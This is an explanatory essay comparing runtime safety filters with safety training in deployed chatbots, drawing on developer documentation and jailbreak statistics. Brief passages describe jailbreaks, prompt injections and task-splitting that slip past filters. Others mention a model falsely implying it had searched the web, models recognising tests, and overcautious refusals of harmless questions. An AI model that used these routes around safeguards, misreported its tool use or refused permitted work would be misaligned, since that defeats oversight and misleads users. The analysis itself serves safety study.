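# Runtime Filters and Safety Training for Deployed Language Models

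## Two places to put safety in a deployed model

A deployed language model is a large language model that people outside the company that made it can use, through a chat window or a programming interface. Its developer can build in safety in two places. Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request, so that the model declines harmful requests or handles them safely. A runtime filter is a system that checks the user's request (an input filter) or the model's response (an output filter) while the model is in use, and can block, stop or reroute the response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper presenting a filter model with downloadable weights, describes such filters as becoming a standard layer of deployed systems, though developers disagree about whether to run them by default.

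A chatbot with all of these safeguards might receive two requests about toxic gas. One user asks for instructions for making mustard gas, a chemical weapon. Another has a toddler at home and asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas if mixed. The second is a sensible question about household safety, but a crude vocabulary check would treat the two alike because both concern toxic gas and the chemicals that produce it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar pair in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to illustrate the distinction it wants its filters to make. Its rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

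### The input filter

Both requests reach the input filter first. Its core is a classifier, a model that scores whether a text belongs to a category, here harmful or harmless. A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam" (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). Anthropic produces many of its examples from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the method, includes an extract on chemical weapons that lists explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model writes requests and responses for each category, and the classifier trains on them. The parent's question belongs in the harmless category, with the household chemicals.

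The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the filter acts when that score is above a threshold. Suppose the mustard gas request scores 0.97 out of 1 and the parent's question scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the request and allows the question. But Google warns in its guidance for developers that classifiers can overgeneralise from words that appear mostly in harmful training examples, and "poisonous gas" might raise the parent's score to 0.6. The filter would then block a harmless exchange, which is a false positive. If the user reworded the mustard gas request so that it scored 0.3, the filter would let a harmful exchange through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

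Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, uses four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The default threshold for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm is medium for both requests and responses. Microsoft's example of safe text in the violence category is "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!", which a list of banned words would probably block.

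The filter may also examine more than the question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on the current Claude Fable models run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A toxicology leaflet that the parent attached could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not.

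When an input filter flags a request, the developer decides what happens next. Microsoft's service returns an error that names the category. Many chatbots show a stock apology. For most blocked topics, Anthropic's apps send the request to a less capable Claude model and tell the user, so after a false positive the parent still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder intervention, in which the system responds to a classifier's alarm by adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer the response.

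### The safety-trained model

A request that passes the input filter goes to the model, which safety training has taught to decline harmful requests. To train any neural network, a program repeatedly runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Safety training applies this process to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them. The resulting tendency to decline is spread through the weights, so an engineer can't change it by editing a line in a list of forbidden subjects.

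If the training has worked, the model declines to explain how to make mustard gas and tells the parent to keep bleach away from ammonia. If it hasn't, the model may refuse the parent or add too many warnings to a useful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model the company released in September 2026, includes tests for both faults. The model may instead help the first user, perhaps because the request is a jailbreak, an input designed to get a harmful response that the safeguards should prevent.

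The share of jailbreaks that get past training alone varies greatly between models and tests. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without filters. The model refused 14% of them. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. The two companies used different prompts on different subjects, so the gap between 14% and 91.5% doesn't measure two years' progress. Neither figure describes ordinary traffic, because the prompts were designed to defeat a model.

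The most serious case is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them, so a method that extracts only one answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues therefore judge their filters mainly by whether anyone can find a method that works on nearly every question in a domain.

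### The output filter

Suppose the first user has found a jailbreak and the model begins to comply. The response appears one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. After every token, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. When the estimate passes the threshold, the filter stops the response. The user keeps any text already shown, so the filter has to act before the useful details appear.

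The surrounding software has to act just as promptly. During a test of an early version, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The team traced the success to a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, so harmful text reached the user even though the classifier had worked.

An output filter has a clear advantage over an input filter because it checks what the model wrote. A user can disguise the purpose of a request for a dangerous recipe, but a usable answer still has to include the recipe. Google adds that output classifiers can catch harmful text that the model produces unintentionally in response to a request that seemed harmless. The parent's answer could still be blocked, because it names the combinations of products that release toxic gas, and a classifier could mistake that warning for instructions.

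Some responses also look harmful only when read alongside the question. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that it replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and response together. Successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power, which Anthropic then had to find ways to offset.

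### Several imperfect layers

Combining these safeguards is called defence in depth. Each safeguard is imperfect, but a harmful request must get past all of them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. On Anthropic's 10,000 prompts, adding filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This is strong evidence that the filters caught much of what this model missed, but the prompts were synthetic, and human attackers later found one universal jailbreak during a public trial.

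Harmless requests must also pass every layer, and each additional layer can block some of them by mistake. In the same evaluation, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with far broader filters, which blocked almost all questions about biology, and it expected many false positives.

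### What each safeguard changes

Safety training changes a model's weights, while a filter leaves them unchanged and controls what passes in and out. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the public and has the full set of filters, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5 with some of them lifted. The ability to find and exploit software flaws is present in both. Safety training doesn't reliably remove dangerous knowledge either, since a jailbreak can only extract a recipe that the model is still able to produce.

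Because the filter is separate, its developer can change it without retraining the model. Two months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from outside experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. People asking about their lab results or studying biology were interrupted less often, and the model behind the filter was still Fable 5. Fewer blocks could also mean that more harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful content and to research with both medical and military uses, but gives no figure.

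Keeping the filter separate from the model is also a weakness once the weights leave the developer's control. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's filters. The developer may publish a filter with the model but can't make anyone use it. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so it is still present in a downloaded copy, though further training can undo it.

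### Past inputs and future inputs

Safety training and filters both learn from examples, so both depend on how closely those examples resemble what users will send later. A distribution is the set of things that can turn up and how often each one does. A café owner might write down every order in March and use the list to decide what to bake in April. The list is a good guide if April's customers order from the same mix as March's and no customer's choice affects another's. Statisticians call such orders independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. In machine learning, the i.i.d. assumption is that training, test and deployment inputs are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. When it holds, test results permit statistical guarantees about performance in use.

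Then a heatwave arrives and everybody wants ice cream. The March list was accurate, but it no longer helps much. This change in orders is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a system's training or testing and those it meets in use. A rival could do more damage than the weather. If she learns that the café runs out of almond croissants by ten o'clock, she can send her friends in at eleven to order nothing else. Those orders don't come from the March mix, and they aren't independent of one another, because she chooses them for their effect on the owner's plan.

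A chatbot's past conversations may not represent its future ones. The mix changes when the product gains new features or attracts different users, and attackers can read each refusal before writing their next attempt. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which automated attackers respond to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attacks, which is much harder than achieving a good average. A model that resisted 99% of attempts would still have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt may need fewer.

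Filters have these problems too. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a paper on cheaper safety classifiers, cites earlier research in which language-processing models relied on superficial patterns and performed worse under distribution shift. A classifier trained on last year's attacks may miss newer ones for the same reasons as the model it protects.

### What is left for a filter to do

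The company behind a popular chatbot has an enormous record of what people ask, including thousands of requests from worried parents and a good number from people who wanted weapons. If safety training covers that record thoroughly, and future requests resemble it, the model should handle nearly all of them well. A filter would then mostly add delay, expense and false positives. OpenAI goes part of the way towards this position by building safety tests from difficult conversations in its production data and running them without its filters, so the model must meet the standard by itself. It also hopes that future models will never trigger its misalignment monitors, although these are meant to detect unauthorised actions by the model, while filters guard against misuse by users.

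Real user data can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and for a chemical weapon a single successful attack may be too many. That alone doesn't justify a filter, because a filter trained on the same data could have the same gap. A filter is worth adding only if it stops some harmful exchanges that the trained model would let through. It might do so because it examines the finished response, because it was trained on different examples, or because its developer can retrain it soon after a new attack appears. Whether real user data can make filters unnecessary therefore depends on how much future requests differ from past ones, and on how often the filter and the model fail on the same request.

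## What developers do and the reasons they give

Google leaves the adjustable filters on its Gemini models off unless a customer turns them on. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers on any model that could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, combine safety training with filters. Companies that publish their models' weights leave the filtering to whoever runs a copy. Most of these companies explain what they do more fully than why they do it. A default setting is weak evidence of a company's reasons, since a company might leave a filter off because it trusts the model or because customers complained about blocked requests.

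### Google's defaults

Companies that build products on Gemini use a programming interface called the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for its filters, lists five categories that a customer can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. The customer can set a threshold for each, but for Gemini 2.5 and every later model, all five filters are off by default, including the one for jailbreaks. Google attributes this to "the model's inherent safety" and adds that the model's default behaviour covers most use cases.

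A November 2025 version of Google's documentation listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and the stricter "Block some" for the rest. "Block some" stops content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google described this level of blocking as a baseline "designed to work for most use cases", and it now makes nearly the same claim about the model's own behaviour.

"Block none" and Off both let everything through. Under "Block none", according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, the filter still scores each exchange and returns the scores so that an app can apply its own rules. Off gives the customer no scores, so a company that never changed its settings would lose an easy way to find out how often harmful text was getting through.

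Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, also makes Off the default filter setting, starting with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sample request in *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for these customers, still labels medium blocking as the default. The label is apparently left over from earlier models.

Two of Google's filters stay on even when the customer chooses the Off setting, one for child sexual abuse material and one for sensitive personal information such as bank account numbers. In its guide for app developers, Google also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms covered by protections that nobody can disable. The guide doesn't explain whether these protections come from a separate filter or from the model's training, but for child sexual abuse material, at least, Google doesn't rely on the model's inherent safety alone.

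Elsewhere Google strongly recommends safety classifiers to people building applications, because even a model with safety tuning and a well-designed prompt can produce harmful content. Google can recommend them and still leave its own filters off by default if it thinks each customer should decide. Google gives the example of a video game, whose writers may want dialogue that a filter would rate as dangerous. But many customers probably never open the settings, so Google in effect decides for them. Microsoft, by contrast, turns on its filters by default for the OpenAI models it hosts.

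Google cites no test results for "inherent safety". The phrase may refer to better safety training, good results in private evaluations, or both. Google doesn't mention user data or claim that it has trained on enough real conversations to make the filters unnecessary, although someone could infer this.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to use classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to exempt some trusted users from them. It also plans to keep looking for new jailbreaks through its own tests and bounties for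 outsiders. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic would give these models protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

The policy is voluntary. Since version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, it has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendation is that each developer make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, which will probably require safeguards that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat. It doesn't mention classifiers, so a developer whose safety training met that standard could comply without a filter. Anthropic's decision to keep classifiers on its own models suggests that it doesn't expect training alone to be enough. Even with classifiers, it declines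 to guarantee success against "continually adaptive attackers".

OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards, but its latest work puts more emphasis on the model itself. It tests GPT-6 Astra without filters, then adds classifiers in production that it says make jailbreaks much harder. Staff and automated systems later look for signs of abuse that got through. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that detect misuse for cyberattacks by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For Astra, it kept the classifiers and invested more in training the model to refuse.

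One of Astra's safeguards combines the two approaches. OpenAI uses a system outside the model to flag potentially high-risk accounts, and safety training has taught the model to refuse a broader range of requests from them. This lets OpenAI be stricter with a small group of users without making the model less useful to everyone else.

OpenAI has kept its filters even as its training has improved. Astra resists jailbreaks far better than its predecessor, but it is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" in cybersecurity ability, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage. If a model's abilities grow as fast as its resistance to attack, the case for a filter may be as strong as before.

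### The 2024 survey and xAI's later filters

In 2024, one developer reported that it trained on user data and didn't restrict answers to particular prompts. For its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent an 85-question survey to six companies. Only xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, filled it in. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents instead, and OpenAI declined to provide any information.

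Zhipu answered yes when asked whether it monitored conversations with its most capable models and restricted answers to specific prompts, to avoid supporting harmful or criminal activity, while xAI answered no. xAI answered yes when asked whether its chatbot supplied user inputs for training by default, and Zhipu answered no.

xAI's two answers could look like a single policy of using user data instead of filters. But both questions asked for a yes or no, and xAI gave no reason for either answer. It also told the institute that it had no safety team yet, though interviews were starting, and that its models weren't at the frontier. A young company that simply hadn't built any filters would have answered in the same way. Zhipu's motive is a little clearer. It reported 48 people working on content security, and its targets included a leakage rate of 0.02% for most unwanted content and no public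 notices from regulators.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) describes input filters on the company's API and a fixed prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), the model scored 61% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with a human baseline of 22%. xAI presents its filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge as a response to results like this. It also filters requests related to self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

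The following spring, safety training worked well in chat but poorly when the model was asked to carry out tasks. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model helped with almost none of the harmful requests in a chat test, but it complied 30% of the time in AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. xAI said it would explore additional safeguards such as real-time monitoring, which would work outside the model.

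xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, describes safety training and system prompts as the first two layers of its safeguards. Input filters and filters for particular topics are an extra layer "on some deployment surfaces", so two people using the same model may not have the same protection. SpaceXAI also promises never to switch users silently to another model. Anthropic does switch models after a block, but it tells the user.

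### Companies that publish weights

Meta and the French developer Mistral have published the weights of many of their models, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use filters. In the 2024 index, reviewers criticised Meta for publishing weights because malicious users can easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Meta had referred the institute to its public posts on safety testing and open-source AI.

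Publishing weights reveals little about what a company thinks of filters, because no developer can force a filter on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes weights but runs a separate risk control system around the service it hosts.

### Real user data as a stated reason

Google doesn't argue in its Gemini API documentation that training on real conversations makes filters unnecessary. OpenAI builds difficult tests from production data and still runs classifiers. xAI comes closest to using real inputs as that argument requires, but it uses them, mixed with synthetic examples, to train its input filters.

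xAI has also acknowledged a difficulty with the argument. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company writes that it is hard to anticipate all the ways in which the public might use a model, because the range of applications is large and still growing.

Outsiders would struggle to check such an argument anyway. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives a company a point if it names the main products and services whose usage data go into its model. The center's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and *xAI Transparency Report* give neither company the point. DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to collect prompts, uploaded files and chat histories, but doesn't make clear which of them it uses for training. Without this information, nobody outside either company can compare its training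 data with the requests its model receives.

Developers have also varied in how much they disclose about their filters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about earlier models, says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic outlined their classifiers reasonably well and gave decent evidence that they work. It criticises Google DeepMind for publishing almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI for mentioning filters without explaining what they were or how well they performed. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does give error rates for its input filter.

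### Reasons against filters

Google's own reason is closest to the redundancy objection, which is that a well-trained model leaves a filter little to catch. Supporters of filters can reply that the amount left to catch depends on the test. While preparing the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI found that its earlier cards had reported results only for English prompts. When the test also included prompts in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, Grok 4.1 answered 5% of harmful requests without any jailbreak when it responded directly, and 7% when it reasoned first. Google also warns its Cloud customers that Gemini can produce harmful responses, especially when somebody explicitly asks for them.

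Filters can also block people who have done nothing wrong. SpaceXAI argues that when a model refuses routine biological work, doctors and researchers become less able to detect outbreaks early. It considers this risk as serious as the risk of helping someone with malicious intent. Filters may also block some groups more than others. At launch, Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring abusive comments, gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups, and a filter with this fault could block comments from the people it is meant to protect.

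These are good reasons to build accurate filters, but they don't clearly favour training over filtering, because a safety-trained model can also refuse harmless requests. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6, with its standard safeguards on, refused none of the harmless tasks in an internal cybersecurity test and complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused. The company designed the test, so the result may not hold for ordinary users. Developers can also exempt some users from restrictions. Anthropic can lift some classifiers for trusted users, and OpenAI is giving selected security professionals access to abilities it restricts for others. These exemptions help people with an established employer more than they help a curious student, and Claude Fable 5's early blocks on harmless biology questions affected both.

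Every filter takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for the system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, and warns that its safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A filter against misuse can be much smaller than that system, so OpenAI's report isn't a guide to how much computing power such a filter needs. A filter that is off uses none, but Google doesn't give this as a reason for its default. Supporters of filters can reply that a developer relying on training alone has to update a very large model whenever it finds a serious gap.

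Filtering a conversation poses less of a privacy risk than storing it once it is flagged or showing it to staff. A user may dislike having another system read a conversation about their health, but the model already reads it, and a filter can score it without keeping a copy. Training on real user inputs requires a company to collect and keep conversations, and the reviewers for the 2024 index criticised companies for doing so. Someone who objects to filters on privacy grounds should therefore be even more worried about replacing them with training on user data. One of Google's permanent filters protects privacy by blocking responses that might reveal somebody's personal details.

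The last objection is that the company building a product knows its users better than the model's developer does. A game studio and a homework app need different rules about violence. Google lets each choose its own thresholds or use the scores in its own moderation system. This is a good argument for adjustable filters, but it doesn't settle what the default setting should be. A studio could turn a filter down as easily as a homework app could turn one up, but the app's developers may not realise they need to. The argument is also weaker for the most serious harms, since no game needs working instructions for a nerve agent.

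### Reasons for filters

One advantage of a separate filter is that its developer can update it quickly, as with Anthropic's narrower biology filter, but not every developer does. Google doesn't update the configurable filter for a model it has already released, although it may change the filter for a later one. A Google Cloud customer who stays on an older Gemini model therefore keeps the older filter. If attackers find a way past it, the customer has to move to a new model or add another safeguard.

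Filters may be most valuable for harms that are severe and rare. If ten out of a million requests come from people trying to make a biological weapon, a model could help all ten and still handle 99.999% of requests correctly. Developers therefore can't tell from a high overall score whether the model refuses the most dangerous requests. They can build a filter specifically for those requests and evaluate it only on how it handles them.

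The developers disagree less about these harms than their default settings suggest. Google's permanent protections cover child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Anthropic's policy requires classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and SpaceXAI's filters cover those weapons along with self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The filters that Google leaves off mainly cover text such as insults and sexual content, which may be acceptable in one product but not in another. They would also protect poorly against rare disasters, because the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do.

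A dedicated filter can still fail. On xAI's own test set, its input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge. When xAI added prompt injections, text intended to override a system's instructions, the filter missed 20%. For restricted chemistry, the miss rate rose from 0% to 12%.

Whether a filter with these error rates is worth having depends on how often it catches attacks that the model misses. Suppose a model helps with 2% of attacks and its filter misses 20%. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.4% of attacks get past both. If every attack that works on the model also gets past the filter, the figure stays at 2%, because the filter stops only attacks that the model would have declined anyway. These rates are close to those that xAI reported for Grok 4.1 under attack, but xAI tested the model and the filter on different prompts, so the results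 don't show how often both failed on the same attack. xAI also used Grok to generate attacks for training the filter. If Grok tends to overlook a certain kind of attack, the filter may have been trained on few examples of it.

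## How safety training works and how far real user data can cover

Safety training comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and usually after some training in following instructions. Developers then teach the model to handle harmful requests, typically in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

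### From a prompt to a trained response

The developer first collects harmful and harmless prompts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a procedure in which each prompt has a label, such as harassment, self-harm or privacy, and each label has a written policy on what the model may provide.

Each prompt then needs a good response. In deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, the response comes from a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model receives the prompt and the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Another model, which can also read the policy, checks the answers and discards unsafe ones. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the reasoning model on the reasoning and the answer. Since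 the reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, the model learns to recall them. The alternative is to include the full policy with every request, which is slower, and the model may still overlook the relevant rule.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, a reward model scores each answer, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For years developers mostly rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle the resulting behavior can be. Given two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, o3 answered one in full and refused the other, apparently because only one sounded malicious.

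Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores safety (*s*) from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness (*h*) on the same scale. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose someone asks how to make mustard gas. A working recipe might score 1 for helpfulness, but its safety score of 0 makes the reward 0. A curt refusal is completely safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and offers to explain how doctors treat exposure might get 0.5. The model therefore learns to give whatever help the policy allows. But an answer with a minor violation could score 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.54. That is more than the helpful refusal gets, so what the model learns depends heavily on how strictly the reward model scores borderline content.

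Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. An automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the new model to malicious requests about illicit activity, though these seemed to be mostly minor failures. In a less controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research towards explaining refusals and suggesting safer alternatives.

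Even simple fine-tuning can greatly reduce unsafe responses. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on WildJailbreak, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 50% to 3%, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning also fell. The safety test used prompts from the same collection as the training, so the 3% figure covers only requests similar to those the model was trained on.

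### Where the prompts come from

A company with a popular chatbot can take prompts from its own logs. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic has used chats in a similar way since 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users that sharing their data would help the company detect harmful content and make fewer mistakes on harmless conversations. Anthropic keeps shared conversations for up to five years and others for 30 days.

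Researchers who don't run a chatbot can use public collections of user conversations. The best known is probably WildChat, which contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed in return to have their chats published without identifying details.

Ordinary logs contain few determined attacks, so developers also pay people to attack their models, a practice called red teaming, and keep the prompts. Language models can write more prompts. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of jailbreaks, used 32 prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming and another 317 that GPT-4 generated. Synthetic prompts are cheap and can cover subjects that users rarely raise, but they may not closely resemble what real users write.

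Developers use real inputs for testing as well as training. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. OpenAI's safety tests include difficult production prompts, which it calls "Challenging Prompts". To find failures nobody has thought to look for, OpenAI uses AI judges to search old conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. This method finds failures that annoy users, but it may miss harmful answers that please them, such as a recipe for a poison.

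### Testing a model on last month's conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most thorough public study of how well past conversations predict a model's future behaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to test their predictions.

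When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the categories of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with Challenging Prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Those prompts were also real, but OpenAI had picked them because they caused trouble, so they didn't represent ordinary use well.

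For GPT-5.4, the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation. Many rates barely changed. The simulation did better mainly for categories whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between their test software and the live product. When they isolated the effect of using conversations from the previous release, the largest error in any category was about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for the i.i.d. assumption, because what people asked in ordinary chat changed little enough over a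 few months for old conversations to give useful estimates.

Real conversations also help because models can often recognise invented tests and may behave differently as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests but only about 5% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

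When the team used WildChat, an older dataset, instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the conversations in the post's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

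The strongest case for real user data rests on results like these and on what OpenAI found much earlier. The company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation and its coding model for malware, but then found people writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Academic safety tests often didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing. A team inventing prompts will miss misuse like this. Logs record it in users' own words, roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, and a developer can add new conversations every month. Logs are probably the best training material for common harms in an established chat product.

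Sheahan and Carroll's results don't show that the developer could switch off its filters. Both studies measured failures with OpenAI's other safeguards in place, so we can't tell from their rates how often the model would fail by itself. They also measured how often failures occur in everyday use, which tells us little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

### What the logs leave out

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding product), conversations with file attachments, and anyone who had opted out of sharing data. "Production traffic" in the main experiments therefore covered only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Most of these exclusions follow from promises to customers, and similar promises limit what OpenAI can train on.

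People who opt out of training may differ from those who don't. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out, as does a patient asking about an embarrassing illness. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic may still process conversations flagged for safety review after a user opts out, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* quotes a clause that allows the company to train on them. But if a user has opted out and a classifier misses a new kind of attack, the conversation isn't flagged and Anthropic can't train on it.

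Business use is harder to cover. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. It normally keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which it keeps almost none of their content. According to an OpenAI help page, these customers can't volunteer their data for training.

Some of the most serious misuse may pass through business accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that criminals have stolen business customers' login details, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's system, now in public beta, keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated systems can search them for signs of misuse. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*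 (Pogorelec, 2026), staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. Anthropic may therefore catch an attack without being able to add it to the training data.

Pogorelec also describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others. Each request in such an attack may look harmless by itself. A developer that trains on individual prompts could have every request in its logs and still label them all as safe.

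Labelling even a single prompt is difficult. Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. A dual-use prompt seems legitimate, but the answer could help someone do harm. They admit that intent is subjective and that their classifier tends to classify some dual-use prompts as malicious. A security engineer and a burglar might use the same words to ask how a particular lock fails. Scoring the answer instead of the intent avoids guessing which of them is asking, but somebody still has to decide how much detail is too much.

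Severe requests are also rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a sample of one million. A developer can search its logs for rare cases and give them extra weight in training, but this helps only if the logs contain such cases and the search finds them.

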